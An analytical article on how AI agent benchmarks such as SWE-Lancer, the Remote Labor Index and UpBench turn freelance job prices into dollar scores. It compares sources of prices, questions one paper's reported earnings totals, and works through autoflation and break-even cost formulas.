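Weighting jobs by price can change a model's score as much as changing the mix of jobs. A model that finishes a $20 transcription but fails a $2,000 animation has completed half the jobs and earned about 1% of the money. SWE-Lancer made dollar scores popular. According to Noever and McKee, the best model tested on it earned roughly $400,000 of the $1 million available. Later benchmarks also attach dollar values to their tasks, but those values don't all measure the same thing.

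### Four prices for one job

Suppose a client posts a job to build a dashboard, with a budget of $250 to $750. A researcher who uses the midpoint values the job at $500, and a program given only the skill tags might predict $300. The client and freelancer agree on $400, and the client pays that amount. Two years later, the freelancer remembers earning "four or five hundred", which a researcher records as $450.

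| Price | Where it appears | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget the client posts | Noever and McKee's starting data | The client may be guessing, and the midpoint of a wide range may be far from the final price |
| Price predicted from tags | Noever and McKee's final values | Large and small jobs with the same tags get the same prediction |
| Sum the client paid | UpBench, SWE-Lancer | It reflects one client's deal with one freelancer |
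| Sum the freelancer reports later | Remote Labor Index | Memory, rounding, and estimates in place of payments |

The sum paid is the most reliable of these because money changed hands. Yi and colleagues propose adding up the payouts for the jobs an agent completes, but they don't publish any totals.

For the Remote Labor Index, professionals reported what they had earned or estimated a fair price for recreating the work from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues don't say how many prices are estimates. About 5% of the projects have no price, and an agent apparently earns nothing for succeeding on them, because dividing the benchmark's total value of $143,991 by its mean price of $632.60 accounts for only about 228 of the 240 projects.

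The reported prices and working hours have a correlation of 0.785, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic. But the same person usually supplied both numbers, and someone who has forgotten the hours can estimate them from the fee. The mean price divided by the mean hours is about $22 an hour, roughly twice what the recruited freelancers had averaged on Upwork. The freelancers may have sold their better-paid projects, or some of the estimates may be generous.

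### An earnings total that doesn't add up

Noever and McKee acknowledge that a posted budget may be "an arbitrary guess by the client", so they trained a random forest to predict a more sensible price. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups jobs using questions such as whether "machine learning" is among the five main tags, then predicts a job's price as the average for its group.

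On jobs the model hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² of about 0.65, explaining about 65% of the variance in price. The typical error is therefore about 59% of the prices' standard deviation (the square root of 0.35). The predictions are accurate enough to tell machine learning jobs from data entry jobs, but they are a rough guide to the price of any single job. Training on more postings might reduce the error. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) uses data on over 1.8 million Freelancer.com postings, about 200 times as many as Noever and McKee had. But a model trained on posted budgets would still predict what clients post, which may differ from what they pay.

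The price is also for the original job, but the model does only the exercise. For example, a model that writes one federated learning algorithm gets credit based on the tags for a whole app.

The reported earnings are harder to explain. At a mean price of $306, the 1,115 tasks would be worth about $341,000, but Noever and McKee give their total value as roughly $1.6 million, which would require a mean of about $1,435.

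| Model | Tasks solved | Reported earnings | Average per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 877 | $1,521,617 | $1,735 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 862 | $1,491,372 | $1,730 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 764 | $1,327,080 | $1,737 |
| Mistral 7B | 474 | $702,372 | $1,482 |

These earnings would be impossible if the mean price were $306, because even a model that solved every task would earn only $341,000. Noever and McKee report the $1,735 average for Haiku but don't reconcile it with the $306 mean.

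They also conclude that Mistral tended to fail the more expensive tasks. But if the total is $1.6 million, the tasks Mistral failed averaged about $1,400, slightly less than the ones it solved. The 238 tasks Haiku failed averaged about $329, which is odd if harder tasks pay more. Until someone explains the total, the number of tasks solved is a much safer measure than earnings.

### A salary in place of a fee

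The Celonis posting, which became a quiz, shows how a few listings could distort such a total. Its recorded price is $38,290, converted from the midpoint of a salary-sized budget of €20,000 to €50,000. A model that passed the 60-minute quiz would earn as much as it would from 125 tasks priced at $306 each. About 33 such listings would raise the total from $341,000 to $1.6 million.

There is no evidence that this happened. Noever and McKee describe prices of roughly $50 to "$5,000+", so they may have given this task a much lower value, but the printed record shows only the posted range and its midpoint, with no predicted price.

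Their rule for unusually expensive jobs is also unclear. When the model predicted too low a price, they "capped" it at the client's maximum budget, but a cap can only lower a price. If they actually replaced low predictions with the maximum, the Celonis quiz would be worth $54,700, and the total would depend heavily on the clients who entered the largest budgets.

A simple precaution is to leave out extreme prices. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), OpenAI and Upwork trimmed the top 1% of posted prices in their November 2026 study. The same rule would remove about 11 of Noever and McKee's tasks.

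### Counting projects and counting dollars

In the Remote Labor Index, dollars earned is the total price of the projects an agent completes successfully. Mazeika and colleagues published these figures for the first agents they tested:

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
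| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4, though it completed one fewer project. Manus completed six projects, 2.5% of the total, but earned only 1.2% of the money. This doesn't show that it could do only unusually cheap work, because six projects at the median price of $200 would have earned even less, $1,200.

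A few projects account for much of the benchmark's total value. The most expensive one cost $22,500, almost 16% of the total. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4% and earn 13 times as much as Manus. If graders reversed their decision to accept it, the agent's share of the benchmark's value would fall from almost 16% to zero.

The gap between the two measures may have narrowed since then. The Center for AI Safety found in July 2026 that agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, and long projects generally cost more. But its report doesn't include dollar totals.

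### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also define autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if clients use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than the freelancer:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), min_j cost(AI_j)) / Σ cost(H)

cost(H) is the freelancer's price for a project, and cost(AI_j) is the cost of running agent j on it. The sums cover all the projects. An agent that fails a project has an infinite cost, so the formula uses the cost of another agent or the freelancer instead.

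Here is an invented example with three projects and one agent:

| Project | Freelancer | AI | Cheapest successful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound effect | $40 | $50, succeeds | $40 |
| Dashboard | $360 | $50, succeeds | $50 |
| Animation | $1,600 | Fails | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $1,690 |

Autoflation is 1 − 1,690/2,000, or 15.5%. The agent completed 67% of the projects and earned $400, or 20% of the $2,000. Scale Labs defines a separate measure, cost savings, as the average percentage saved per project. If the sound effect counts as no saving, this average is 29%. A company could therefore report any of four percentages for the same three results.

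Autoflation also assumes that the client knows in advance which agent will succeed, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a real client would pay.

### UpBench's break-even formula

Yi and colleagues include failures in their calculation. They give the expected net value of a way of doing a job as

E = sV − c

where s is the chance of success, V is what a successful result is worth to the client, and c is the cost, which the client pays either way. To compare two methods, they calculate the job value at which both have the same expected net value:

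V\* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

H is the method with the higher success rate and higher cost, and L is the other method. If the job is worth more than V\*, the client should choose H.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of UpBench's jobs alone and 51.2% after human feedback. Suppose an attempt costs $2 without feedback and $12 with it (both figures are invented). V\*, the job price above which feedback is worth paying for, is then 10/0.114, or about $88. On a $50 job, the expected net value is $17.90 without feedback and $13.60 with it. On a $200 job, it is $77.60 without feedback and $90.40 with it, so the feedback is worth paying for.

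Yi and colleagues use this model to divide jobs into three ranges by value. An AI agent alone is best for the least valuable jobs, an agent with human feedback is best in the middle, and a human alone is best for the most valuable. But the middle range can disappear. If a freelancer charges $50 and succeeds 95% of the time, hiring the freelancer becomes better than using the agent with feedback when a job is worth about $87, just below the value at which feedback becomes worthwhile. If the freelancer charges $100, the agent with feedback is the best choice for jobs worth between $88 and $201. Yi and colleagues call the analysis illustrative and the thresholds approximate.

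The formula also requires V, the value of the work to the client, which the marketplace doesn't record. A payout is what the client spent on the work. If the two were equal, a freelancer who charged $100 and succeeded 95% of the time would have an expected net value of −$5, and clients would have no financial reason to hire one. Clients presumably expect the work to be worth more than it costs.

### The cost of failures and checking

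Prices work better as a measure of what a client could save. Suppose a client first tries AI, which costs c and succeeds with probability s, and hires a freelancer at price P if it fails. Assuming the client can recognize a failure, the expected cost is c + (1 − s)P, so trying AI is worthwhile only if P is greater than c/s.

In the first Remote Labor Index tests, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and a grader took 11.4 minutes to check the result. At $22 an hour, the check adds $4.18, so each attempt costs $6.52. Manus had a 2.5% success rate, so a client would have to check 40 deliverables on average to find one good one, which would take over seven and a half hours. The 40 attempts would cost about $261, nearly two thirds of it for checking, so AI was worth trying only on projects that would otherwise cost more than that.

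The agents in the July 2026 tests succeeded more often but could also spend much more. The table below shows the break-even price if an agent uses its whole budget, excluding the cost of any checking.

| Agent | Spending limit | Success rate | Break-even price at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 |

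These are maximum figures, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough for most projects to finish within them. Even so, the cost of running the AI is no longer negligible next to a median project price of $200. With Fable 5's spending limit and Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the break-even price would fall to $363.

Clients can't avoid the checking by giving it to another AI, at least if it is as lenient as the July judge.

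### What else affects a price

Noever and McKee treat dollars earned as a sign of economic impact, as do Mazeika and colleagues. But a price also depends on where the freelancer lives, how well each side bargains and how many good reviews the freelancer has. A client might pay $60 for a logo from a designer in Pakistan and $300 for a similar one from a designer in the United States. An agent that matched the $300 logo would earn five times as much as one that matched the $60 logo, without being any more capable.

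Differences between professions are even larger. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which took a freelancer 29 hours. Dollar totals from a freelance benchmark and a legal one therefore aren't comparable measures of how much work an AI can do.

Reputation has also come to matter less in the fields most exposed to AI. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026), summarizing a study by Siddiq and Zhang, reports that freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired after ChatGPT's release. It also reports that demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. The same work could therefore sell for less than before, even if it were no easier to do.

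Old job prices may not match what the same work is worth today. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust their prices for inflation and think the prices probably understate the work's current value. That may be wrong for generative AI and creative work. Allwork.Space reports that average earnings per contract for such work have fallen on Upwork, although some of the fall may come from a shift toward simpler jobs.

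Dollars earned also measures what clients used to pay people. If an AI could do all this work for a few dollars a job, competition would probably push prices down too. The AI's maker would collect much less than the benchmark's total, and much of the benefit would go to clients.

### Why prices are still useful

Counting jobs is also flawed because it gives a $15 job the same weight as a $22,500 one. Price is a rough but practical way to account for a job's size. MakhanaMornings reports that in the OpenAI and Upwork study, AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month. Their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related contracts in the first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of jobs, but they suggest that larger budgets mostly pay for more work.

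Prices also give researchers a common unit for very different jobs. There is no natural way to add a floor plan to a sound effect, but both have prices, and the cost of running an AI is in dollars too. Researchers can weight each job by the price the client and freelancer agreed on, so they don't have to decide how much each job should count.

A benchmark that reports earnings should also give the number of jobs completed, the source of the prices and the result without the most expensive job. Removing the $22,500 project would raise Manus's share of the dollars from 1.2% to 1.4%. The difference would be far larger for an agent that had completed that project.
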